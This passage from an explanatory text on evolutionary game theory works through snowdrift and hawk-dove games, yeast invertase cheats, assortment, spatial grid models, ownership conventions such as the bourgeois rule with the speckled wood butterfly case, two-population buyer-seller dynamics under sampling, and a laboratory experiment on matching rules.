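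If c lies between b and 2b, a driver who shovels alone is worse off than one who stays stuck. With b = 15 and c = 20, the payoffs T, R, S and P are 15, 5, −5 and 0. Staying in the car is now the dominant action, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, call it the blizzard game. h* rises smoothly to 1 as c approaches b, so behaviour doesn't change suddenly at the boundary. If c is more than 2b, clearing the road isn't worthwhile even if both drivers shovel.

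### Yeast cells that share their sugar

Yeast cells face a similar problem. They grow best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose, but they can live on sucrose if they make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two sugars. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the splitting happens near the cell wall, and a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the simple sugar it produces. The rest drifts away, and other cells can use it. Making invertase uses up resources, so a cell can gain by making none and living off the sugar that other cells produce.

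Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden tested this in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009). They created cheat strains that make no invertase and let them compete with producers. In most cases cheats and producers settled into a stable mixture. Each cell shares sugar with many others at once, so the researchers couldn't measure the four payoffs from separate encounters. They inferred the kind of game from competition in well-mixed cultures, where each strain outperformed the other when it was rare.

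They explained the mixture with a model in which growth is not proportional to sugar. Let f be the share of producers, and measure sugar so that each cell in an all-producer culture gets 1. A producer then gets 0.01 + 0.99f and a cheat gets 0.99f. If growth were proportional to sugar, a producer's advantage would always be 0.01 minus what it loses by making the enzyme, so the same strain would win at every f.

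But suppose growth is the square root of sugar, so that a little extra helps a hungry cell far more than a well-fed one, and that the enzyme costs 0.02. In a culture of cheats, a rare producer grows at 0.08 while the cheats don't grow at all. In a culture of producers, a rare cheat grows at 0.995 and the producers at 0.98. The two strains do equally well when about 6 per cent of the cells are producers. (The square root and the cost are invented for the example.)

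The yeast therefore resembles the snowdrift game in that the rarer type does better, but its payoffs differ from the two drivers'. A cheat's advantage follows a curve rather than a straight line, steep when producers are rare and almost flat when they are common.

The best mixture for the group can also differ. The drivers' average payoff, like the traders', is highest when nobody plays hawk, but MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, report that a yeast population can do best with some cheats in it.

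Ordinary yeast cells can also adjust to what others do, unlike a driver who must choose without knowing the other's choice. Glucose suppresses their production of invertase, so they make the enzyme mainly when others aren't supplying sugar. In *Games microbes play*, a talk about the experiment, Gore described this as the optimal strategy for a snowdrift game.

### Meeting one's own type

In a well-mixed culture, producers and cheats have the same surroundings. In many populations, however, individuals mostly meet relatives, who tend to behave like them, a pattern biologists call assortment.

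Suppose that with probability r a player's partner is certain to be of the player's own type, and that otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. In the V and C game, two hawks each earn C/2 less than two doves do. Against a random partner, hawk's advantage over dove is (V − hC)/2. Hawk's overall advantage is therefore

(1 − r)(V − hC)/2 − rC/2,

which is zero when

h = V/C − r/(1 − r).

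The advantage still falls as h rises, so this mixture is stable. If the formula gives a negative number, hawks die out.

For the traders, V/C is 2/3. If r is 1/4, then r/(1 − r) is 1/3 and the share of hawks falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A hawk then meets another hawk half the time, and a dove meets a hawk a quarter of the time. Both earn 7.5 on average, compared with 5 under random mixing. No hawks remain once r reaches 0.4.

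The same formula covers the snowdrift game, with c/(2b − c) in place of V/C, and it still holds when c is large enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma. With b = 15 and c = 20, c/(2b − c) is 2, so shovellers survive only if r is above 1/2. At r = 0.6 they make up half the population. Doebeli and Hauert point out that cooperation depends on assortment in the prisoner's dilemma but survives without it in the snowdrift game.

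William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a costly act of help can spread if the relatedness of helper and recipient exceeds the cost to the helper divided by the benefit to the recipient. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) describes how George Price's work in 1970 changed the interpretation of this rule. Under the new interpretation, help can spread if enough of it goes to other helpers, whether through shared ancestry or in some other way. If r is relatedness, the traders' game would have no hawks among full siblings, for whom r is 1/2.

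The calculation assumes that each player always plays hawk or always plays dove. This assumption does not affect the equilibrium under random mixing, but it does under assortment. Relatives who randomise have the same probability of playing hawk, but they may still choose different actions when they meet.

Consider a rare mutant who plays hawk with probability p, while everyone else does so with probability h. Two such mutants earn V/2 − p²C/2 each on average. A small increase in p therefore costs the mutant pC per unit of increase against its own type, and gains it (V − hC)/2 against everyone else. With r and 1 − r as the weights, the cost and the gain balance at p = h when

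h = (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r).

For the traders with r = 1/4, this is 0.4, not 1/3. Randomisers also sometimes play hawk unless r is 1, because occasional aggression against unrelated doves raises their payoff and two relatives will seldom both be aggressive at once.

### Neighbours on a grid

If offspring settle close to their parents, neighbours will often be relatives. This can help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators on a grid can survive in clusters, because those inside a cluster mostly meet each other. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli found in 1996 that a grid lowered the share of hawks in the hawk-dove game as well.

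Christoph Hauert and Doebeli reached a different conclusion in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004). In their model, every site on a grid holds a cooperator or a defector, which plays against all its neighbours. According to EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, the occupant then competes with its neighbours to fill the site. A neighbour can take over only if it has earned more than the occupant, and its chance of doing so is proportional to the difference. In a well-mixed population, this rule leads to the replicator equation.

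Hauert and Doebeli rescaled the payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0. T is then 1 + h* and S is 1 − h*. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, used a similar rule on a grid where everyone has eight neighbours, and found three ranges:

| Defectors under random mixing (h*) | Cooperators on the grid |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Almost everyone |
| Between 0.1 and 7/9 | Fewer than under random mixing, often by more than 0.1 |
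| Above 7/9 | None |

The upper limit comes from a lone cooperator surrounded by defectors. The cooperator earns S eight times, or 8(1 − h*), while each adjacent defector earns T once, or 1 + h*, and nothing from other defectors. The cooperator earns at least as much as each neighbour only if h* is no more than 7/9.

Suppose getting home is worth 15 and shovelling costs 13.5, so h* is 9/11. A lone shoveller earns 1.5 from each of eight neighbours, 12 in all, while each neighbour earns 15. The shoveller may therefore copy a neighbour and stop, but then nobody nearby shovels and they all earn nothing from each other. Shovellers would not disappear under random mixing, because when they are rare, the few gains from exploiting them are spread over the whole population and almost every defector earns nothing. On the grid, a shoveller competes with the same defectors who profit from the shovelling.

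The shape of the clusters also matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in compact blocks with few defectors along their edges. In the snowdrift game, players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form thin branches that defectors can exploit from both sides. Doebeli and Hauert attribute the loss of cooperation to this pattern. Taylor and Day place the change in shape at the point where b equals c, though they say they find it perplexing.

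Fu and colleagues measured the shapes by comparing how often cooperators meet each other with how often they meet defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators always met at least three times as many cooperators as defectors. In the snowdrift game, they met more defectors than cooperators once h* passed about 0.32. Fu and colleagues call this negative assortment, but their baseline is an even split rather than the share of cooperators in the population. If only a third of players cooperate, cooperators meet more defectors than cooperators even under random mixing. The measure describes how exposed cooperators are to defectors, but it doesn't by itself show that cooperators meet each other less often than chance would predict.

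They also suggest that biologists could use the shapes to tell which game microbes are playing. This would work only when conditions are fairly hard for cooperators, because when cooperators give up little, they spread as one large cluster in both games.

The assortment formula can't predict these results, since it assumes that everyone competes with the whole population. On a grid, neighbours who help each other also compete for the same sites. Doebeli and Hauert review models in which this competition cancels the benefit of living near relatives. They suspect that in the snowdrift game it may outweigh the benefit and put cooperators at a disadvantage, but they leave the question open.

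### Copying a neighbour or replying to one

The 1996 and 2004 results conflict because Killingback and Doebeli assumed that players always copy their most successful neighbour, while in Hauert and Doebeli's model success only raises the chance of taking over a site. Hauert and Doebeli regarded their finding as robust to such details, and it does hold on several grid shapes, whether players update together or one at a time.

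Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, disagreed about the update rule. They simulated all the main types of symmetric game with several rules, and argued that some earlier simulations, including those in a survey by Hauert, had stopped long before the population settled. They also compared each grid with a random network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours, to separate the effect of having few partners from that of having partners who are each other's neighbours. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) reports that a grid has a significant effect only when many of a player's partners are each other's neighbours.

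The researchers' later review, *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics* (2009), gives the value of T above which a grid harms cooperation instead of helping it. With R = 1 and P = 0, this value is about 1.7 if players copy the best neighbour and about 1.15 if they follow the rule based on payoff differences. The traders' game has a T of 1.67 on this scale, so a grid would slightly help its doves under the first rule and harm them under the second.

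Both rules involve copying. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues instead had players respond to their neighbours' actions. Each player works out which action would give the higher payoff if the neighbours kept theirs, and if that means changing action, does so with some probability. Shovelling gives the higher payoff when the share of neighbours who shovel is below 1 − h*.

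With the traders' payoffs and eight neighbours, this means a driver shovels if at most two neighbours do and stays in the car otherwise. One stable arrangement has alternating rows of shovellers and drivers who stay put. Each shoveller has two neighbours who shovel and earns 36 from eight games, but would earn 30 by stopping. Each driver who stays put has six neighbours who shovel and earns 90, but would earn 60 by joining them. Players average about 7.9 per game, compared with 5 under random mixing. The pattern would break up if the shovellers copied their higher-earning neighbours.

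In simulations by Sysi-Aho and colleagues on a grid of 10,000 players, about 70 per cent cooperated when h* was 0.2 and about 30 per cent when h* was 0.8. Random mixing gives 80 and 20 per cent, so the grid lowers cooperation when h* is 0.2 and raises it when h* is 0.8. Cooperators survived at every cost ratio, including those above 7/9, where they die out if players copy one another. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023) describes a similar contrast in a three-strategy game, where a grid harms cooperation if players imitate but not if they choose best replies.

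Hauert reports that when players on the grid randomise, they become more cooperative than under random mixing if they update one at a time, but less cooperative if they all update together. The timing makes no such difference for fixed types.

In *Games microbes play*, Gore reported that spatial structure always helped the producers in yeast, contrary to what Hauert and Doebeli's model predicts. This is evidence against applying the model to yeast, but not against the model's mathematics, because the cells' payoffs are curved and their sugar can spread beyond the nearest neighbours.

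### Hawks and doves that move

Players on these grids never leave their sites. In *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, Yao, Xu and Cooney (2025) instead let hawks and doves move between neighbouring patches in a row. Each animal plays against all the others in its patch. Higher payoffs lead to more births, and crowding causes deaths, so patches with higher average payoffs can support more animals.

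In one version the animals move at random. If hawks move sufficiently faster than doves, an even spread of both types can become unstable and break up into regions with different mixtures. These are called Turing patterns, after Alan Turing, who showed that random movement can create patterns as well as smooth them out. If one patch happens to have more doves than the others, payoffs there are higher and its population grows. Hawks multiply there too, but many soon leave, which lets the doves build up further. Yao and colleagues found that as hawks became more mobile, the total population grew and both types earned more on average.

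In the other version, animals prefer neighbouring patches where their own type gets a higher payoff. The chance of choosing a patch is proportional to e^(w × payoff), where w measures how strongly they respond to payoff differences. With w = 1, an animal is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one patch as another if its payoff there is 1 higher. Patterns can form when doves are better than hawks at moving towards high payoffs. Each animal seeks a higher payoff, but the simulated population ends up smaller and with a lower average payoff than a well-mixed one.

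Yao and colleagues also described the movement with differential equations that treat the population as a continuous density. When hawks and doves wander at the same rate and doves respond strongly to payoffs, the equations predict patterns with infinitely fine detail, which no real population could form. The problem goes away if hawks wander faster, or if animals judge payoffs over a wider area instead of at a single point.

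## Owners and intruders, buyers and sellers: what roles change

A grid changes who meets whom. Suppose instead that partners still meet at random, but differ in a way both can see. For instance, one of the two market traders reaches the empty pitch a few seconds before the other. Arriving first doesn't make the pitch more valuable or a fight easier to win, so the payoffs stay the same. But a trader can now follow a rule such as "insist if you came first, give way if you came second".

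Biologists usually call the two roles owner and intruder. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) called a difference between contestants an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither what they stand to gain nor who would win a fight. They gave no example, because they thought every real difference probably has some effect on one or the other. But they argued that a difference with no such effect could still settle a contest. If so, ownership could settle contests peacefully even when owners are hardly any stronger than intruders.

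### The bourgeois rule and its opposite

A player who may be either owner or intruder has four pure strategies: play hawk in both roles, play dove in both roles, play hawk only as owner, or play hawk only as intruder. Maynard Smith called "hawk if owner, dove if intruder" the bourgeois strategy.

This example uses the traders' values of V = 12 and C = 18, leaves out the 3 from regular customers, and assumes that every trader is the owner in half of all encounters. When two bourgeois traders meet, the owner gets 12 and the intruder gets 0, so each averages 6. A trader who always plays hawk against bourgeois opponents gets 12 as owner but an average of −3 as intruder, because the owner fights back, for an overall average of 4.5. A trader who always plays dove against them gets 6 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 3.

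| | Against hawk | Against dove | Against bourgeois | Against the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 12 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Bourgeois** | −1.5 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| **Opposite rule** | −1.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 |

Bourgeois is an ESS because no other strategy does as well against it. The last column shows that the opposite rule, under which the intruder takes the pitch and the owner leaves, is an ESS by the same margins. In a bourgeois population, a trader who always plays hawk loses L half the time, when intruding, and one who always plays dove loses G half the time, when owning the pitch. Both rules are therefore stable in every anti-coordination game.

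The mixed strategy is no longer an ESS once mutants can act on their roles. If everyone ignores ownership and plays hawk with probability 2/3, every strategy earns 2 against them, so a few bourgeois traders do as well as the rest. But when two bourgeois traders meet, they average 6 each, whereas a randomiser who meets one averages only 4, so bourgeois spreads.

Ownership coordinates the players' choices, just as the coin that Anna and Ben could both see did. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves a general correspondence between stable role strategies and correlated equilibria.

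Finding out who owns what may take effort. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, models this by subtracting an amount from the payoff of a player who finds out its role. With the traders' numbers, a strategy of finding out one's role and acting on it stays stable as long as this amount is below 1.5, the difference between 6 and 4.5.

### Why no stable strategy is mixed

Reinhard Selten showed in 1980 that the traders' case is typical. In a paper reprinted as *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988), he proved that if two opponents always have different roles, an ESS must be a pure strategy, even if they have incomplete information about each other's role.

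Geritz gives a short proof for the case in which both players know their roles. If a strategy in which owners randomise between hawk and dove is an ESS, both actions must earn an owner the same payoff, as in any mixed equilibrium. A mutant that always plays hawk as owner, but behaves like everyone else as intruder, therefore earns the same against ordinary members as they earn against each other. The strategy can then be stable only if ordinary members do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

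A strategy that randomises as owner can't be an ESS. At equilibrium, an owner who randomises must earn the same from hawk and dove, so a mutant that behaves differently only as owner does as well as the ordinary strategy. This remains true when mutants meet each other, because an owner always faces an intruder and mutant intruders behave like ordinary ones. Selection therefore doesn't remove the mutant. The same argument rules out randomising as intruder.

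Without roles, mutants that play hawk too often sometimes meet each other, but owners that do so never meet each other, because owners meet only intruders. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Based on Bayesian Games* (Kôno, 2010) analyses a hawk-dove game where two animals in the same role may meet, which violates Selten's condition that they never do.

### Which rule takes hold

Selten's theorem doesn't determine whether a population will follow the bourgeois rule or its opposite. The opposite rule looks absurd because whoever takes a pitch would have to give it up to the next arrival. The payoff table leaves this out because it treats each contest separately. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of the opposite rule in a social spider. When something drives one of these spiders from its refuge, it runs into a neighbour's web, the neighbour runs into another, and a series of spiders may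 move. Geritz adds that the bourgeois rule is far more common.

Real differences between the contestants help explain this. Suppose the roles are stronger and weaker, and the stronger animal wins a fight with probability p. If the weaker one always plays hawk, the stronger one averages 12p − 18(1 − p) from fighting and 0 from leaving. Fighting is better than leaving when p is above 0.6, so the rule that the stronger gives way is stable only when p is below 0.6. The rule that the weaker gives way is stable whenever p is above 0.4.

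Maynard Smith and Parker call a rule paradoxical if it favours the contestant with less to gain or less chance of winning a fight. They found that such rules can be stable in contests of endurance too. But paradoxical rules are hard to reach, because a population that starts by ignoring a difference in what the two contestants stand to gain evolves towards the common-sense rule.

Alan Grafen objected that even the common-sense rule may fail. In the calculation for bourgeois, every player has both roles equally often. An animal that is always the intruder wins nothing by respecting ownership. If it can reproduce only by winning contests, it also has no future reproduction to protect by avoiding injury. In the V and C game, C is then too low for it to give way. Grafen calls a difference that creates such permanent losers a divisive asymmetry.

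Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that either rule is stable only if fights would do enough damage, even though animals in a population that follows the rule normally never fight.

People may settle some questions of property in the same way. In *Spontaneous Order*, Sugden (1989) describes a fishing village in Yorkshire where the first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide could take the driftwood. Two stones on top of a pile marked it as that person's property until two more tides had passed. David Hume argued in 1740 that property began with conventions that developed gradually. In *Property*, Sugden (2005) asks whether self-interested people could arrive at such rules without law.

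The hawk-dove game partly explains why people respect ownership, since nobody gains by ignoring it when everyone else respects it. But the opposite rule would enforce itself just as well, so Sugden, quoted in *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013), argues that we should ask how a convention starts. He says that a convention reinforces itself once clearly more people follow it than any other, so the one that catches on fastest wins. People pick up a rule more easily if they know a similar one from elsewhere. Sugden's drive to work crossed a bridge too narrow for two cars, and he guessed correctly, by analogy with "first come, first served", that the driver nearer the bridge would have the right of way. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), a laboratory experiment with people, found that possession led only to the bourgeois rule.

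### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

The best-known evidence for an arbitrary ownership rule in animals came from the speckled wood butterfly, which Nick Davies studied in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the summer of 1976. He published the results in 1978 and later described the work to Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. Males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females. When a second male flew in, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds, and then the intruder left.

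Davies netted owners, waited until another male had settled in the patch, and released them. The newcomer won every time, even if he had held the patch for only a minute or two. Davies also released some owners while their patches were still empty. These owners quickly reclaimed their patches, so being netted didn't seem to have disabled them. When he reversed the roles, the same two males reversed their behaviour, as the bourgeois rule predicts. He hadn't known of Maynard Smith and Parker's article when he began, but theorists eagerly took up his result.

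Later work went against it. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, review field observations in which another male moved into a patch while its owner was away. The former owner usually won the patch back. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over patches, and the contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days.

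Other researchers suggested that the male in the sun was warmer and flew better, while the net had cooled its rival. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ruled out both this explanation and ownership as an arbitrary signal through experiments on two populations. They suggest instead that aggressive males tend to become owners and then keep winning, partly because each win makes the next more likely. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* partly supports this, finding that more active males won more contests, while age and body shape mattered little. A sunlit patch also seems worth fighting for. When Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, let females choose between an owner and a male without a patch, owners got about twice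 as many matings.

Davies admitted to Sridhar that he had accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly. He still thinks that intruders in the wood he studied left so readily because patches were plentiful and most males eventually got one. That would explain why the contests were short, but not why the former owner was always the one to leave.

According to Leimar and McNamara, owners usually win because they are better fighters or value the territory more. Observing that owners win can't show that a species uses an arbitrary rule, because strength and motivation lead to the same outcome. Davies's experiment was a better test because it swapped the roles and kept the animals the same. Without support from later studies of the species, there is little evidence that ownership alone settles contests in nature, although the bourgeois rule shows that it could.

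### Two groups and a saddle

An owner at one pitch may be an intruder at the next, but buyers and sellers in a market may keep their roles for good. Suppose each buyer meets a randomly chosen seller, and the two play the game with payoffs 15, 9, 3 and 0. A hawk insists on a better price and a dove accepts a worse one to close the deal. Let x be the share of hawks among buyers and y the share among sellers. A buyer's advantage from playing hawk is 6 − 9y, which depends only on what sellers do. With a replicator equation for each group,

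dx/dt = 9x(1 − x)(2/3 − y)

dy/dt = 9y(1 − y)(2/3 − x).

The two shares define a point in a square, with x along the bottom and y up the side. The shares still do not change when both are 2/3, since hawks and doves earn 5 in both groups. But suppose 67 per cent of buyers and 66 per cent of sellers are hawks. A buyer earns 0.06 more by playing hawk than by playing dove, and a seller earns 0.03 less. Hawks spread among buyers and decline among sellers, so the difference between the groups grows.

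To see how fast, let u be the distance of x from 2/3 and v the distance of y from 2/3. As long as both are small,

du/dt = −2v and dv/dt = −2u.

Adding the two equations shows that u + v shrinks at a rate of 2, and subtracting them shows that u − v grows at a rate of 2. The resting point therefore attracts in one direction and repels in another, which makes it a saddle.

Small differences near the mixed point therefore grow, and almost every starting point leads to one group of hawks and one of doves. A group's odds are its number of hawks divided by its number of doves. The two replicator equations imply that the ratio of the buyers' odds to the sellers' odds grows at a rate of 9(x − y). If buyers start with the larger share of hawks, this ratio is above 1 and keeps rising, so buyers keep the larger share and the two shares can't both settle at 2/3.

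Suppose buyers start with a larger share of hawks than sellers. While both shares are below 2/3, both rise, and the buyers' share passes 2/3 first. While both are above 2/3, both fall, and the sellers' share drops below 2/3 first. Either way, the buyers' share ends up above 2/3 and the sellers' share below it. From then on, hawks spread among buyers until nearly all of them are hawks, and die out among sellers. If sellers start with the larger share, the outcome is reversed.

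The exceptions are starting points on the diagonal of the square, where the two shares are equal. Setting x = y = h turns each equation into the traders' replicator equation for one population. A single population always stays on this diagonal, so the same point is stable for one population and unstable for two.

Oprea and colleagues proved that two groups reach a pure equilibrium from almost every start whenever the action with the higher payoff always spreads, as Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022) explain in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*. If one group learns faster than the other, the starting points that lead to the mixed state no longer form a straight diagonal but still form only a thin line. Arigapudi and colleagues also note that essentially the same results hold for a single population whose members can act on their roles. If x is the share of owners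 who play hawk and y is the share of intruders who do, the bourgeois rule is the corner where x is 1 and y is 0. This agrees with Selten's theorem, since a pure pair of strategies in a game with roles is dynamically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, a result that *On the evolutionary selection of sets of Nash equilibria* (Balkenborg and Schlag, 2007) describes as well established.

When traders take turns at owning, the bourgeois rule gives them all the same average payoff. Buyers and sellers never switch roles, so in a pure equilibrium everyone in one group gets 15 and everyone in the other gets 3.

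The starting point decides which group gets the 15, unless people sometimes make mistakes. In *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2021) let members of each group reply to a random sample of the other group's past moves and occasionally choose at random. Over a very long time, the market moves back and forth between the two pure equilibria but is mostly in the one that takes fewer mistakes to reach.

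Suppose buyers sample twelve past moves and sellers six, with V = 12 and C = 18. If buyers are the hawks, two buyers playing dove by mistake can be enough to reverse the roles. A seller whose sample includes both mistakes sees dove in a third of the moves, which makes hawk as good as dove. If sellers are the hawks, it takes at least four mistakes to make buyers the hawks again. The sellers, whose samples are smaller, therefore play hawk most of the time. Bilancini and colleagues find that the group with larger samples has the advantage when C is more than twice V, subject to some limits on the sample sizes.

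### Buyers and sellers who see only a few dealings

Arigapudi and colleagues doubt that house sales look like either pure equilibrium. Their casual observation is that buyers and sellers usually share the gains fairly evenly, and that negotiations often break down. They suggest that this can happen because newcomers to a market can't see what everyone on the other side does. People who judge by a few past dealings may choose the action with the lower payoff, and then we can no longer conclude from the saddle that the populations will end up at a pure equilibrium.

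They consider two ways for newcomers to choose a strategy. In action sampling, a newcomer knows the payoffs, looks at what k randomly chosen members of the other group did, and adopts the best reply to that sample. In payoff sampling, a newcomer doesn't need to know the payoffs or what opponents did, but tries hawk k times and dove k times, each time against a new opponent, and adopts whichever earned more on average. Newcomers could also watch other people's results instead of trying the strategies themselves. Under both methods, they stick with their choice, and choose dove in a tie.

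Suppose 99 per cent of buyers are hawks and 99 per cent of sellers are doves, and that newcomers try each action twice. A new seller usually averages 0 from hawk and 3 from dove, and so chooses dove. But about 2 per cent of new sellers meet one dove while trying hawk. They average 7.5 from hawk and adopt it.

A new buyer usually averages 15 from hawk and 9 from dove. About 2 per cent meet one hawk while trying hawk, so they average 7.5 and adopt dove. The exceptions are therefore twice as common among newcomers as in the existing groups, and the population moves away from the pure equilibrium. From any start except the two pure states, both groups end up with about 58 per cent hawks. Everyone averages about 6, and a third of all dealings are between two hawks.

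This resting point is not a Nash equilibrium because hawks are at 58 per cent, below 2/3, so hawk still has a higher payoff than dove. Some newcomers choose dove anyway because their few trials went badly.

The general condition for leaving a pure equilibrium comes from the same count. If a share e of the other group does something unusual, a newcomer with a sample of k sees it with a probability of about ke. Seeing it twice is so unlikely that it can be ignored. One sighting changes the newcomer's choice only if the sample is small enough. With the traders' payoffs, these are the sample sizes that one unusual opponent can tip:

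| | One dove among hawks makes a newcomer choose hawk | One hawk among doves makes a newcomer choose dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Action sampling** | k = 1 or 2 | k = 1 |
| **Payoff sampling** | k = 1 to 4 | k = 1 or 2 |

Arigapudi and colleagues prove that the stability of the pure equilibria depends on the average sample size of newcomers in each group, counting a sample as zero if it is too large for one rare observation to change the newcomer's choice. If the product of the two averages is more than 1, both pure equilibria are unstable, and the groups reach a mixed state from every other starting point. If the product is less than 1, both pure equilibria are stable. In the example of payoff sampling with k = 2, each average is 2 and the product is 4, so both pure equilibria are unstable.

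Action sampling makes this harder. With the traders' payoffs, the product never exceeds 1, whatever the sample sizes. But if T rises from 15 to 16, h* becomes 0.7, and a newcomer who sees two hawks and a dove now chooses hawk, because 2/3 is below 0.7. Suppose three quarters of newcomers see one dealing and the rest see three. The average for the first column is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The average for the second is 0.75, because one hawk changes the choice only of newcomers who see a single dealing. The product is 1.125, so both pure equilibria are unstable, and each group ends up with about 55 per cent hawks.

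If the better informed quarter saw only two dealings, the product would be about 0.94 and the pure equilibria would be stable. They would also be stable if that quarter saw four, because one dove among four is too few to change anyone's choice. A slightly larger sample can therefore make a pure equilibrium unstable, because a rare action is easier to notice, while a much larger one makes it stable again. Arigapudi and colleagues give an example with the same arithmetic. In games where T + S = 2R, action sampling leads away from both pure equilibria only if many newcomers see a single dealing, some see a few more, and h* isn't too close to 1/2.

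A mixed state can be stable at the same time as the pure equilibria. Suppose the share of hawks among sellers falls by 1 percentage point. More new buyers then choose hawk, and if the increase is less than 1 point, the disturbance dies away. When everyone uses action sampling with the same sample size of two or more, the increase is always more than 1 point, so the two groups end up in a pure equilibrium, as they would with full information.

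But a mixture of small and large samples can weaken the response. In one of their examples, h* is 0.95, and 30 per cent of newcomers see two dealings while 70 per cent see fifty. Nearly everyone with a large sample plays hawk and keeps doing so if the other group changes a little, so only those with small samples react. Both groups settle at about 80 per cent hawks from about 88 per cent of starting points.

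With payoff sampling, the mixed state is stable even if everyone has the same sample size k, as long as k is below 20 and both the hawk's gain and the dove's loss, measured as fractions of R, are above 1/k. Arigapudi and colleagues also calculated the outcome for 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes. Action sampling led to a pure equilibrium in 90 per cent of them, and payoff sampling in about half. The result therefore depends heavily on how people learn, but these percentages don't measure how often real markets would reach a pure equilibrium, because the researchers chose the combinations.

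*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023), which replaced the earlier paper, gives reasons why people who keep choosing the worse action may not learn to collect more evidence. First-time buyers keep entering the housing market, where they deal with experienced investors, and good information may be expensive. People also tend to believe that a small sample reflects the whole population more closely than it does. The paper studies coordination games, but a hawk-dove game between two groups becomes a coordination game if we swap the names of the sellers' actions.

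Negotiations may also fail for reasons other than small samples. A buyer who doesn't know the lowest price a seller would take may insist on too low a price, even with perfect knowledge of how sellers usually behave. Arigapudi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such private information. They propose testing their own explanation with an experiment in which participants see only what their own opponents do, to check whether the two groups still separate into hawks and doves.

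## A laboratory test: the same people under two matching rules

The traders' payoffs come from an experiment by Oprea and colleagues, who had the same students play under two matching rules, with the same payoffs, to see whether the rule alone would change their behavior. In theory, two thirds of a single population should play hawk, but when two populations play only each other, everyone in one should play hawk and everyone in the other should play dove.

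### Twenty periods of two minutes

The participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with 12 in each of seven sessions and 10 in an eighth. Each session had twenty periods of 120 seconds. The computer assigned each student a random action at the start of a period, and the student could then switch at any moment, as often as they liked. The screen showed hawk as A and dove as B. Payoffs built up continuously, so a student who spent half a period at 15 and half at 9 earned 12 for the period. Students earned $17 on average, including $5 for showing up.

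Under one-population matching, each student played everyone else in the room at once and received the average payoff. Under two-population matching, each student played only the members of the other group, usually six people, and again received the average. Averaging kept the incentives of random mixing but removed the luck of being paired with a particular opponent.

The software put every student in one of two groups at the start of the session, though the groups mattered only under two-population matching. After ten periods the rule changed, from one population to two in four sessions and from two to one in the others. The instructions mentioned both rules, but the students never learned which one applied, and the payoff table and the screen stayed the same. Any change in their behaviour was therefore a response to their payoffs and to what others were doing.

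### What the rule changed

The table compares the predictions with end-of-period results, which Oprea and colleagues estimated by fitting straight lines to the second-by-second data.

| | One population: predicted | One population: found | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of hawks** | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| **Gap between the groups** | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
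| **Efficiency** | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Efficiency is the students' total payoff as a percentage of the maximum possible total, which is an average of 9 per student. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone earns the same. When half the students earn 15 and the other half earn 3, the coefficient is 1/3.

With one population, the share of hawks reached two thirds within a few seconds and stayed close to it. The students showed no sign of moving toward all playing dove, which would have paid them 9 each instead of the 5 they could expect at the mixed equilibrium. With two populations, the shares of hawks in the two groups steadily diverged. All four differences between the two rules are statistically significant, even when each session counts as a single observation.

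The predicted gap under one-population matching is 21 points, even though the groups meant nothing there, because two groups of six will seldom contain exactly the same number of hawks. If each student is a hawk with probability 2/3, the numbers match only about a quarter of the time, and on average they differ by 1.27 students, or 21 per cent of a group. The prediction is always positive because the smaller share of hawks is subtracted from the larger. It assumes that students keep their actions for most of a period. If everyone kept switching independently, the groups' averages over a whole period would be closer together.

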